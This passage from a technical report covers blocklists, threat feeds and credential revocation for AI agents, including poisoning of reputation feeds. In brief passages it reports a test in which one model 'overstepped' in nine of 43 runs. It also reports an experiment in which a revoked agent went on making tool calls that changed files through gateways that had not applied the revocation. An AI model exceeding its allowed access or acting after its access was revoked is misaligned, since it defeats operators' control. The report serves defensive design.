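The pandemic list shows how hard it is to measure a blocklist's accuracy with one number. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 of its domains within four hours of listing and judged three of them legitimate, an error rate of about 1%. But 71% of the domains were unreachable, and others were parked or forwarded visitors elsewhere. Only 29 sites were clearly either abusive or legitimate, and counting only those raises the error rate to about 10%. The unreachable sites may well have been malicious sites that someone had already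 shut down, so the true rate could be near either figure.

A rival pandemic list from DomainTools did worse, with 13% of the sampled sites legitimate and 6% pandemic-related abuse. Many of the legitimate sites, including that of a welding equipment supplier in Wuhan, had just used a word connected with the pandemic. Quad9's *Help*, a post for owners of blocked COVID-19 sites, also described a rise in reports of false positives. New honest and fraudulent sites can look much the same from outside, with a recent registration, no history and a topical name. The same is true of new agents, so errors may fall most heavily on newcomers.

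Checking a second service doesn't always resolve doubt about a listing, because services can disagree. *Evaluating Cyber Threat Intelligence Accuracy Completeness Relevance and Freshness* describes a February 2025 test that compared a weighted verdict on each of 600 indicators with the verdicts of three services. The weighted verdict matched AlienVault's for 87.4% of the indicators, VirusTotal's for 79.4% and MetaDefender's for 39.6%. The weighted verdict can be wrong too, but the gaps are wide enough that whether an agent refuses a party could depend on which service its operator chose.

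Even correct information may be in a form that software can't use. Jin and colleagues found that over half of the STIX indicators they studied had their content in narrative prose, and that only 0.09% included a rule for detecting an attack automatically. They also found incorrect values in 19% of the data on threat actors. By "incorrect" they meant that publishers hadn't used the format's fields as intended, not that the accusations were false. Software can still go wrong if a field it relies on contains the wrong sort of information.

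### How late the entries arrive

Li and colleagues used the same monitored addresses to measure delay. In most scanner feeds, the typical entry appeared one to three days after the scanner first reached those addresses, but in one feed the delay was nearly nine days. In the 2020 comparison, the few indicators that both paid feeds listed appeared in the second feed about a month after the first, on average.

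In the STIX data, about 72% of web addresses appeared no later than the day VirusTotal first recorded them. File signatures were much slower to appear, which is a serious weakness because 54% of malware samples are active for only 24 hours, according to research that Jin and colleagues cite. Speed also depends on the publisher. When Google Safe Browsing flagged a domain on the pandemic list, it did so before the coalition 96.3% of the time. The coalition mainly contributed domains that Google never flagged.

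For agents, a delay of days could make a listing almost worthless. A fraudulent agent that closed a deal every ten minutes would close 432 in the three days before it was listed, and it could then move to a new identity.

Entries can also stay too long. After the coalition switched to automatic checking, it rarely removed a domain, even though owners and hosting companies clean up hacked sites. In three of the malware feeds in Li and colleagues' study, over 40% of the entries had already been listed two years earlier. Some of those servers may have been malicious all along, but a subscriber can't tell from an entry whether anyone has checked it since it was added.

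### How many networks block on shared lists

Since the lists contain errors, it matters whether people let software act on them. Few organisations disclose what they block, so Li, Akiwate and colleagues, in *Clairvoyance*, devised a way to find out from outside. It relies on older computers that number every packet of data they send from a single counter, as Windows did up to version 7. The test goes as follows:

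1. The researchers send the computer a packet from their own machine and note the number on the reply.
2. They send it packets with a forged sender's address, taken from a blocklist.
3. They send another packet from their own machine and note the number on the new reply.
4. If the number has jumped, the computer must have answered the forged packets, so nothing blocked them. If the two numbers are consecutive, a firewall probably stopped them.

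The researchers repeated this on about 220,000 US machines, with nine popular public blocklists. They also sent each machine packets that appeared to come from 20 unlisted addresses, so they could exclude machines that blocked traffic for other reasons. About 2% of the machines (4,253) consistently used at least one of the nine lists. Roughly a quarter reliably blocked at least some of the listed addresses, which suggests they used another source of threat data. The two network operators who agreed to share their settings confirmed the results for their own networks.

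A quarter is far below the 59% of network operators who told Ramanathan and colleagues that they used lists to block traffic directly. Neither figure represents networks in general. The operators who answered the survey probably care about security more than most, and the technique works only on old machines with little traffic, which are probably less protected than most. Still, automatic blocking based on shared data was evidently common by the end of 2019, despite the errors that Li, Dunn and colleagues had measured.

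### Where the reports come from

A shared list depends on reports, but most members of sharing schemes supply none. The coalition admitted 738 people to its main sharing group, but only 47 contributed any indicators, and ten people supplied 90% of the total. Most security companies don't share their findings either. Vasan and colleagues cite a recent measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared what they found. In *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, Daniel (2025) partly blames competitive pressure. Daniel has a stake in the matter as head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security companies exchange threat data. The explanation is still plausible, because vendors sell the same information that a scheme asks them to give away.

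Writing a good report also takes a lot of work. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners who regularly produce threat information at five organisations, and 17 cited the risk of exposing sensitive information as a difficulty. Thirteen had trouble separating signs of an attack from ordinary activity in their logs. The work was still largely manual, and only three of the 18 used language models for it.

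Language models might increase the supply of reports. Vasan and colleagues tried Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on evidence from 49 malware samples and five real attack campaigns they had replayed in a controlled network. The models separated malicious indicators from harmless ones better than fixed rules did, and when told to put privacy first, they removed nearly all the victim's identifying details. But they recovered only a fraction of the indicators in the evidence and made some claims that the evidence didn't support. Vasan and colleagues conclude that an expert has to review each step. Newer models may need less supervision, but an unsupported claim in a blocklist is a false accusation, and a model could produce thousands quickly.

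The US government has tried to encourage sharing by giving companies a free channel and protection from lawsuits. After Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets agencies and companies exchange machine-readable indicators in real time. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

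| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The Record reported that the inspector general's 2024 report criticised CISA for the steep fall in participation and for missing information about the programme's funding. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that shared indicators fell 93% from 2020 to 2022. Most of the fall occurred because a single federal partner stopped supplying indicators, after having provided about 9 million.

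The recovery in 2024 depended just as heavily on one contributor. A cybersecurity platform joined that March and soon accounted for 89% of the collection open to all participants and 83% of the one for federal agencies. If it left, the volume would collapse again, and subscribers could easily mistake the fall in matches for a drop in attacks.

High volume also did not make the information useful. In 2019 and 2020, participation and volume were both growing, but the inspector general found that the quality of the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. For the 2025 report, the inspector general surveyed 135 participants, and only ten replied. They found the programme useful, but satisfied users are more likely to reply. The programme costs about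 $1 million a month to run. If that cost was steady, the cost per indicator fell from over $11 in 2023 to a little over $1 in 2024, purely because one large contributor had joined.

CISA told the inspector general that it had no immediate plans to close the programme, but the law behind it is less secure. The law lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, and Congress has since extended it only to 11 December 2026 (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), a long-term renewal stalled because Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insisted on adding a provision about speech. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November that banks, utilities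 and other industries wanted the legal protections to last until 2035. The SAFE draft has no such protections.

### How likely a listed agent is to be malicious

When an agent finds a potential partner on a list, the chance that the accusation is true depends partly on how rare malicious agents are. Suppose a list catches 60% of malicious agents and wrongly includes 0.5% of honest ones. The table applies these rates to 100,000 agents.

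| | If 1% are malicious | If 0.1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents | 1,000 | 100 |
| Malicious agents on the list | 600 | 60 |
| Honest agents | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Honest agents on the list | 495 | about 500 |
| Chance that a listed agent is malicious | 55% | 11% |

The list is equally good at telling malicious agents from honest ones in both columns. When malicious agents are rarer, there are fewer for it to catch and slightly more honest agents for it to flag by mistake. In the right-hand column, nearly nine out of ten refusals would be of honest agents. Whether even 55% is enough to justify a refusal depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

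More generally, a listing multiplies the odds that an agent is malicious by the share of malicious agents the list catches, divided by the share of honest agents it wrongly includes. Here the multiplier is 60% divided by 0.5%, or 120. If 1% of agents are malicious, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise to 120 to 99, which is the 55% probability in the table.

To make a list more trustworthy, its publisher should usually reduce false accusations first. In the right-hand column, catching 90% of malicious agents instead of 60% would raise the chance that a listed agent is malicious only from 11% to 15%. Cutting the share of honest agents wrongly listed from 0.5% to 0.05% would raise that chance to 55%. For it to reach 99%, even when one agent in a hundred is malicious, the list could include no more than about one in 16,000 honest agents.

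Requiring two lists to agree also reduces wrongful refusals, but it misses more malicious agents. Suppose two lists have the rates given above and make mistakes independently, and 0.1% of agents are malicious. An agent on both lists then has about a 94% chance of being malicious, but only 36% of malicious agents are on both. If the subscriber instead refuses any agent on either list, it catches 84% of malicious agents, but only about 8% of the agents it refuses are malicious.

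Real lists are unlikely to work this neatly. The two vendors' lists in the 2020 comparison overlapped so little that a subscriber who required them to agree would have discarded nearly every entry. When lists agree, they may have copied from each other or from the same source. Li and colleagues found that 93% of one feed's entries also appeared in a larger feed, but they couldn't tell whether this was due to copying or to both publishers seeing the same attacks.

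The table also counts every agent equally, but subscribers encounter busy agents more often than idle ones. If each wrongly listed honest agent received ten times as many requests as each listed malicious one, only about 11% of the matches in the left-hand column would involve a malicious agent. If a feed wrongly listed GitHub, Li and colleagues would count one mistake, but the feed's subscribers would encounter it many times a day.

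There appear to be no published measurements of any of the three inputs: the share of agents that are malicious, the share of those that a list would catch, and the share of honest agents that it would wrongly include. AISI's finding that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs doesn't supply the first, because it describes how often one model misbehaved in one test with its safeguards off. Error rates for older lists don't supply the third, because they measure the share of entries that are wrong, not the share of honest parties that are listed.

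A publisher could avoid needing all three by checking a random sample of its own entries, much as Bouwman and colleagues did when they visited 50 newly listed domains a day. If 40 out of 100 sampled agents were honest, about 60% of the entries would be correct, however common malicious agents were. The publisher would have to repeat the check regularly and report how many cases it couldn't settle, because these can make the result much less certain. On the pandemic list, the unreachable domains meant that the error rate could be anywhere between about 1% and 10%.

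## How listings and revocations reach agents

Even an accurate entry is useless until it reaches the software that decides whether to deal with the accused agent. That software can ask the publisher about each agent it encounters, or it can keep its own copy of the whole list. The choice affects how soon a new entry takes effect, what the publisher learns about its subscribers, and what happens when the publisher's server is down.

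### Asking about one party at a time

Mail servers usually get listings by querying a blocklist. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) traces the method to 1997, when the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie began keeping a list of addresses that had sent them spam. They first sent the list directly to network managers' routers. Many managers couldn't use that format, so Rand and Vixie put the list into the domain name system (DNS), which every mail server could already query.

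Suppose a server subscribes to a list at bad.example.com, and a computer at the address 192.0.2.99 tries to send it mail. The server then does the following:

1. It reverses the four numbers in the address, giving 99.2.0.192.
2. It adds the list's domain, giving 99.2.0.192.bad.example.com.
3. It looks up that name in DNS, as it would look up a website.
4. If DNS has a record under the name, the address is on the list. If there is no record, it isn't.

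In Levine's example the publisher has stored two records under that name:

| Record type | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
| A (address) | 127.0.0.2 |
| TXT (text) | "Dynamic address", followed by a link to a page about the listing |

The first record is the listing itself. Its value, 127.0.0.2, is a conventional code for "listed" and isn't an address to connect to. The second record gives the reason, usually with a link to more information, and mail servers often copy it into the rejection they send back. In this example, the publisher listed the address only because it is dynamic and doesn't accuse anyone of sending spam. A server that reads only the first record will still refuse the mail.

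Some publishers use different codes to show why an address is listed. A list might use 127.0.0.2 for servers that forward anybody's mail, 127.0.0.4 for computers infected with malware, and 127.0.0.6 for addresses that are both. But Levine found that mail servers mostly treat any code as a reason to refuse. If a feed listed agents for both proven theft and slow delivery, careless subscribers would probably punish both the same way.

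Each reply also has a lifetime, during which the server may reuse it without querying the list again. Levine recommends lifetimes of several days for a list of dynamic addresses, which changes slowly, and a few minutes for a list of active spam senders.

Every DNS-based blocklist of IPv4 addresses must contain a test entry for 127.0.0.2 and must not contain one for 127.0.0.1. If 127.0.0.2 is missing, the publisher has probably emptied the list or shut it down. If 127.0.0.1 appears, the list is matching every address. Publishers of agent feeds could do the same with little effort by always listing one invented agent and never listing another.

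The method reduces subscribers' privacy. A mail server queries the list for nearly every message, so the publisher can estimate how much mail its subscribers receive and who sends it. An agent that looked up each potential partner would reveal even more, because the publisher would learn whom the agent was about to do business with.

Organisations that query a list heavily usually keep a private copy, which stops the publisher from seeing their queries. Vixie later described a format, the response policy zone, that needs no queries. The subscriber's DNS server receives the whole list once and then only the changes. The two servers authenticate each transfer, and the publisher can send a notice as soon as the list changes. A list of agents would be small enough to handle this way, because 100,000 entries with a 32-byte fingerprint each would take up about 3.2 MB.

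### Threat indicators in STIX and TAXII

Security teams also keep copies, but their entries contain much more than an address and a code. STIX, the format in which Jin and colleagues found so much misplaced data, is a standard from OASIS, an industry standards body. An indicator against the translation agent from the opening example might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
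  "id": "indicator--3f2b8c1e-7a4d-4e59-9c60-1d8a5b7e2f43",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Translation agent that keeps deposits",
  "indicator_types": ["malicious-activity"],
  "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'translator.example.net']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "confidence": 70,
  "valid_from": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-31T09:00:00Z"
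}
```

The "pattern" field contains the match key, here a domain. The "confidence" field is how sure the publisher is that the entry is correct, from 0 to 100, and "valid_until" is the date after which subscribers should stop relying on the entry.

Both safeguards are optional. According to OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), an indicator without a confidence value has unspecified confidence, and one without an end date has no time limit. The standard's sample indicator, for a file belonging to the malware Poison Ivy, has neither field. The missing end date does little harm in that case, because the file's fingerprint will always belong to that file. But a domain can change hands, so an indicator that identifies an agent by its domain may eventually block the domain's next owner if it has no end date. Subscribers who block only at a confidence of 80 or more must also decide what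 their software does when an indicator has no confidence value.

The standard also lets publishers stay anonymous by omitting the field that identifies them, and the properties common to all STIX objects don't include a signature. A subscriber who downloads an indicator from its publisher over a secure connection knows where it came from, but someone who receives a forwarded copy has to trust the forwarder about its origin.

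A publisher clears an accused agent by marking the indicator against it "revoked". Only the original publisher can do this, and it is permanent. However, anyone who edits an indicator before passing it on must give their version a new identifier, so revoking the original leaves the edited version in force. OASIS also doesn't specify what subscribers' software should do with a revoked indicator, and a poorly written program might keep blocking the agent.

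Subscribers fetch indicators with a companion protocol, TAXII. OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021) describes the exchange, which in outline works as follows:

1. The subscriber's software logs in to the publisher's server and asks which collections it may read.
2. It requests the objects in one collection, adding the time of the newest object it already has.
3. The server returns everything added since then, along with the time of the latest addition.
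4. The software stores the new objects and repeats the request later.

The specification reserves names for "channels", which would let publishers push new indicators to subscribers, but it doesn't define how channels work. Until it does, subscribers have to keep checking for new indicators, and how quickly they learn of a threat depends on how often they check.

A subscriber that requests only new objects receives no notice when a publisher deletes a mistaken indicator from its server. The publisher should therefore mark the indicator as revoked and leave it in the collection, so that the subscriber receives the change as a new version.

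### Revoking a website's certificate

Browsers have tried both asking whether a certificate has been revoked and downloading lists of revoked certificates. When a certificate authority revokes a certificate, it adds the serial number, the time and the reason to a certificate revocation list, which it signs and reissues regularly. The signature proves who wrote the list, and the expiry date stops an attacker from passing off an old copy as the current one. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) notes that the authority can't undo a revocation, so an owner who revokes a certificate by mistake needs a new one.

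To check a single certificate against a revocation list, a browser had to download the entire list. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate had a list of 51 KB, but the largest lists reached 76 MB.

In the alternative, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser sent the authority one serial number and received a signed reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", which it could typically reuse for several days. This used far less data, but the browser had to wait for the reply before opening the page, and the authority learned which site the person was visiting.

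A variation called stapling avoids most of the delay and the loss of privacy. The website fetches a recent signed reply from the authority and presents it with its certificate. Only 3% of the certificates that Liu, Tome and colleagues examined came from servers that supported stapling. Stapling would suit agents well, since an agent could present a recent statement from its issuer and its partner would not need to contact anyone. But the partner would have to refuse agents that present no statement, because a revoked agent would leave it out.

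### Why browsers carried on without an answer

Browsers often sent an OCSP query and received no reply. Nearly all browsers then failed open, which means they carried on as if the certificate were good, rather than failing closed and refusing to load the page.

Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained in ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) why a browser might accept a certificate when it can't check whether the certificate has been revoked. In a hotel or airport, for instance, a wireless network may show a secure sign-in page while blocking all other traffic, including the check on that page's certificate. A browser that rejected every certificate it couldn't check would never let the user sign in. It would also block every site that used a particular certificate authority whenever that authority's server broke down.

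But Langley argued that a check that fails open gives almost no protection. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection, and an attacker who can do that can normally block the OCSP query too. The browser then gets no reply and accepts the stolen certificate. Langley compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because they work nearly all the time but fail during an attack.

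The checks were also slow. A successful query took about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average. Langley announced that Chrome planned to stop making these checks and would instead receive a short list of important revocations through its normal updates. An attacker can block updates too, but has to keep blocking them from the moment of the revocation, whereas a live query only has to be blocked during the attack.

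In 2014 a bug called Heartbleed exposed the secret keys of many websites, and their owners replaced large numbers of certificates as a precaution. Some people advised users to turn revocation checks back on, but ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) argued that this would not make users more secure.

Liu, Tome and colleagues measured certificate revocation using 74 scans of the internet between October 2013 and March 2015. Authorities had revoked more than 8% of the roughly 5 million valid certificates in the scans, a share that Heartbleed probably inflated. Almost 1% of the certificates still in use at the end of the period had been revoked. The researchers also tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. None of the mobile browsers checked for revocation. On computers, every browser tested except Internet Explorer assumed that a site's certificate was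 good when it couldn't find out whether the certificate had been revoked.

Chrome's pushed list contained only 0.35% of all revocations, but Langley had intended to leave out those made for administrative reasons, which were the vast majority. Still, a site's owner could not be sure that a revocation would reach Chrome's users.

Liu, Tome and colleagues disagreed with Langley about the remedy. They argued that browsers should fail closed when revocation information is missing, which would warn users and put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers. They also thought Langley overstated the risk of breakdowns, since authorities could copy their lists and replies across many servers.

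### Full lists and short-lived certificates

Since then, browsers and certificate authorities have largely given up live queries. Heise online's *Schedule published* reported that the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on rules, made OCSP optional and revocation lists compulsory. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gave privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the authority which website someone at a particular IP address was visiting.

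The service also took a lot of work to run. Helme's *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* reports that it handled about 137,000 requests a second, based on figures from Let's Encrypt. The shutdown also ended Let's Encrypt's support for compulsory stapling, which marks a certificate for browsers to reject unless a fresh reply comes with it. According to Let's Encrypt's *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, only a very small percentage of its customers had asked for such certificates.

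Firefox now uses a system called CRLite to keep a compressed record of every revocation on the user's own machine. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025), by Mozilla's John Schanck, describes the method behind the current version. The full record takes up 6.7 MB, less than half the size of the original 2017 design, and updates covering six hours average 26.8 KB. Mozilla puts the total download at about 300 KB a day. Firefox can therefore check for revocations without a huge download or a query that reveals which sites the user visits. Mozilla says that no other browser yet offers this, though it has published the software for others to use. Mozilla enabled CRLite on desktop computers first, then began extending it to Android phones.

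This kind of compression replaces the serial numbers with a small mathematical summary, which can produce false matches. Because public logs record nearly every website certificate, Mozilla can test the summary against all the logged certificates and correct any false matches before sending it out. Nobody has a complete register of agents, so a publisher couldn't check its summary against all of them. If the summary wrongly matched one harmless agent in a thousand, it would flag about 170 of the 170,000 registered agents that Xiong and colleagues counted. A publisher with only a few megabytes of entries would do better to send them uncompressed.

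Shorter certificate lifetimes also make revocation less important, because a stolen certificate stops working when it expires. A reply in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP* mentions optional certificates that last about six days and an industry-wide maximum of 47 days by 2029. A thief who steals a key at a random moment in a six-day certificate's life can use it for three days on average, even if nobody revokes the certificate. Shorter lifetimes also keep revocation lists small, since a list can drop a certificate once it has expired. Schanck (2025), in *CRLite*, expects shorter lifetimes to help reduce the amount of revocation data Firefox downloads.

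An issuer could give agents credentials that last an hour, or even a minute, and refuse to renew them for an agent that misbehaves. It would then not have to send anyone a revocation. But if the issuer's server went down for longer than the credentials last, all of its agents would lose access. Only issuers can use this method, so third parties that publish blocklists would still have to get their listings to subscribers.

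### How long an agent can trust a revoked partner

Suppose a company's server downloads an issuer's revocation list every 30 minutes. The company's agents check their partners' credentials with this server and reuse each result for an hour. The issuer revokes a partner's credential at 12:01, just after the server's 12:00 download. An agent checks the credential at 12:29, and the server, still using its old list, reports that it is valid. The server downloads the new list at 12:30, but the agent doesn't check again until 13:29, so it trusts the partner until 88 minutes after the revocation.

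The longest possible exposure is the download interval plus the cache time, or 90 minutes. The average is 45 minutes if the agent checks again as soon as each answer expires and revocations happen at random times.

| Download interval | Time the agent reuses an answer | Longest exposure | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 65 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
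| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 35 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | None | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

The company would gain most by shortening the cache time, which has little downside because the agents query the company's own server. The last row uses a five-minute interval, the default for Clawdentity's proxies. The company could also count an answer's age from when the server downloaded the list, so that agents discard any answer based on a list more than an hour old. This would reduce the longest exposure from 90 minutes to 60 without extra downloads.

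Faster delivery may hardly matter for blocklists, because an entry often takes days to appear. But the owner of a hijacked agent may notice and revoke it within minutes, and delivery then accounts for most of the time that other agents are exposed.

### Why receiving a revocation is not enough

The calculation assumes that a revocation takes effect as soon as the company's systems receive it. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how this assumption can fail. Agents often reach their tools through gateways, programs that check whether an agent has permission before passing on its request. Gateways store permissions to avoid checking with the issuer every time. If a revocation reaches the company but doesn't reach one of its gateways, that gateway will keep passing on the agent's requests.

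Liu, Yu and Zhang divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The issuer's system puts a signed message in a queue.
- **C2:** The receiving system acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** The receiving system verifies the message and stores it.
- **C4:** Every gateway starts refusing the agent and confirms that it has done so.
- **C5:** A separate check finds that none of the agent's forbidden actions took effect during a set period afterwards.

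A report of success at C2 or C3 doesn't show that C4 has happened. To demonstrate this, the researchers set up eight gateways on separate machines and two receivers, each of which passed revocations to four gateways. They revoked an agent's access and then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the issuer's system recorded a successful delivery. The researchers then sent 225 requests on the revoked agent's behalf. The four disconnected gateways allowed all 112 requests they received, and each request created a real file or database entry. When the connection worked, the gateways refused all 225 requests.

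The result was the same in all 60 repetitions. The share that got through, just under half, only reflects the decision to cut off half the gateways. It doesn't indicate how often such faults happen in practice, which nobody appears to have measured.

A second experiment used a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers revoked its access after its first use of a tool and let it continue its task. When the gateways had applied the revocation, the agent made 31 more attempts across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the revocation had been stored but not applied, the agent made 344 more calls in another 20 runs, which changed files or databases 145 times. GPT-4.1 mini is an old and fairly weak model, so a stronger one might do more.

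Even a gateway that has applied a revocation can only refuse new requests. It can't recall a payment already sent or stop a job the revoked agent handed to another agent. For high-stakes work, Liu, Yu and Zhang suggest that the software coordinating the agents should either pause new tool calls until every gateway has confirmed the change or end the affected parts of the task.

A company can collect confirmations from its gateways because it knows where they are. The publisher of a public blocklist usually doesn't know who has copied the list, so it can't collect confirmations or tell when a listing has taken effect everywhere.

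### When the feed can't be reached

Agents will face the same choice as browsers between failing open and failing closed. Langley's argument against failing open is weaker for many agents. Someone using a stolen certificate usually has to control the victim's connection, but a dishonest translation agent can steal a deposit without that control. It would benefit from failing open only if the feed happened to be unreachable that day.

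The argument applies again if the suspect can interfere with the check. For instance, a malicious gateway might carry the agent's own queries, or a thief might flood the feed's server with traffic just before a large theft. Knocking out the feed would remove protection from every subscriber that fails open. It would also stop business for every subscriber that fails closed, which would suit an extortionist.

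Failing closed blocks legitimate requests even without an attack, because a feed that works 99.9% of the time is still down for nearly nine hours a year. Liu, Yu and Zhang simulated 1,000 gateways in which an operator suppressed access to revocation information at a rate of 20%. When gateways checked each request live and refused it if the check failed, legitimate agents lost 20% of their access. The live checks also required 600 messages per gateway.

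The method that performed best in the simulation sent revocations out as they happened and used a second, independent route to repair any gaps. Each gateway accepted fewer than one request from a revoked agent on average, compared with about 50 when gateways downloaded a log every ten seconds. The method used eight messages per gateway, against six for the log, and caused no loss of access. When the operator suppressed half the information, the method still let through very few requests from revoked agents but exceeded the researchers' limit on messages. The simulation used simplified models of each method, so the rankings could change with real software.

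If the connection drops, an agent can keep using its last signed copy of the list until the copy reaches a maximum age, perhaps a day for a blocklist and an hour for revocations. Short outages cause no refusals, and an attacker has to keep the feed offline until the copy expires to have any effect. After that, the agent could continue with small, reversible jobs but hold back payments and confidential files until the feed returns. For the publisher in the opening example, an outage would then delay a translation by a few hours, which is usually much less harmful than losing the deposit.

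## Poisoning a feed with false reports and fake reviewers

A feed that arrives on time can still be poisoned, meaning that someone has deliberately added false entries or gotten true ones removed. Unlike accidental errors, poisoning targets an agent the attacker has chosen, so a feed with few errors overall may still be wrong about the one agent a competitor wants to ruin.

A competitor might falsely report the translation agent from the opening example as a thief to get it listed. If the agent really is a thief, its operator might try to keep it off the list by having friends dispute every victim's report, or might buy praise to raise its reputation score. A thief could also try to discredit the whole feed by getting GitHub or a large bank listed, because subscribers who see mistakes like that may switch the feed off.

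### What a signature can stop

Publishers can sign their feeds, but a signature shows only who issued a list and that nobody has changed it since. How much signing helps depends on whether the attacker alters the list after it is signed or gets false reports into it beforehand.

| Point of entry | Example | Does the publisher's signature stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter | A competitor files a false report, or files fifty under different names | No, because the publisher signs the false entry in good faith |
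| The aggregator, which combines the reports | An intruder invents, changes or deletes reports before the publisher signs the list | No |
| A copy on its way to subscribers | Someone edits a mirror of the list | Yes |
| The publisher's signing key | A thief signs a forged list | No, because subscribers' software accepts the forgery as genuine |

If reporters also sign their own reports, an aggregator can't invent or alter one without the reporter's key. It can still leave reports out, which would let an accomplice at the aggregator protect a thief. A public record that nobody can delete from makes omissions easier to spot. A publisher can protect itself against a stolen key by requiring signatures from two keys that it stores separately.

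None of this helps against a reporter who lies. The liar doesn't have to break into anything, and the attack works on any feed that accepts reports from people its publisher can't check.

### Ten harmless files

One false report can spread to many antivirus products. Kalkuhl (2010), an analyst at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, describes a 2009 test by a German computer magazine. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to mark it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal, which shares files and scan results with security companies. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file as malicious.

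Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with more files and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. According to Securelist, the company's research site, Kaspersky created 20 clean files, added fake detections for ten of them, and re-uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal over the next few days. After ten days, other companies' products flagged all ten files with fake detections, and up to 14 companies flagged the same file.

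Copying was probably not the only cause. Securelist acknowledged that some products may have flagged the files because their own rules were too aggressive. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), by researchers at Kaspersky's rival ESET, added that several companies flagged only one or two of the files. One product marked them all as "suspicious" rather than malicious, and only in its online scanner. So 14 is a maximum and doesn't show how much a typical company copied.

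The ESET researchers also pointed to a possible side effect of the fake detections. At least two products later flagged a simple "hello world" program made with the same compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program), although nobody had reported that program as malicious.

Kalkuhl blamed the way reviewers tested antivirus products. Some testers treated a file as malicious if enough scanners flagged it, and one test required only four. A company that correctly did not flag the file would appear to have missed a virus, so it had a reason to flag it too. ESET's researchers thought the real problem was that companies and testers weren't examining the files themselves. In Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, Kalkuhl and ESET's David Harley later said they agreed on all the major points.

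In the experiment, the detections came from Kaspersky Lab, so a signature on them would have been valid. The other companies could also get the files and test them, whereas an agent that receives a one-line accusation has much less to check. The spread of such errors between lists is a separate problem.

### Allegations of deliberate sabotage

In August 2015 Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former employees that Kaspersky Lab had gone on to poison its rivals' products in earnest, on and off for more than ten years, partly to punish competitors that copied its work. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever running such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". When Reuters asked two weeks later about emails that seemed to support the story, the company replied that they might not be genuine.

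Attacks of this kind have happened. In March 2013, customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined harmless printer software. Dennis Batchelder, who ran Microsoft's malware research, told Reuters that someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the legitimate file. Microsoft had correctly marked the altered file as dangerous, but the original looked so similar that the program quarantined it too. Batchelder's team eventually found thousands of good files altered in this way.

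AVG, another antivirus maker, received waves of similar files about four times a year for around four years. The waves stopped in early 2013, after AVG built special filters. Kaspersky Lab said that it was also a victim in November 2012, when an unknown party tricked it into flagging files from the Steam gaming platform and two internet companies. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer attack, and nobody has identified the culprits.

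This attack needs no false reports, because the altered file really was malicious. A saboteur could do something similar to an agent by building a copy that steals but has the same tools, wording and response times, then letting it get caught. A detection rule based on the copy's behaviour might also match the original. Checking the evidence for the rule would not reveal the problem, because the evidence would be good. The publisher would need to test each new rule against known honest agents before releasing it.

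### Who may rate an agent under ERC-8004

The largest body of evidence about fake reports on agents comes from the Ethereum standard ERC-8004. It went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. It has three registries:

- **Identity** gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing it.
- **Reputation** stores feedback. Each record contains a number, up to two labels for what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail, such as proof of payment.
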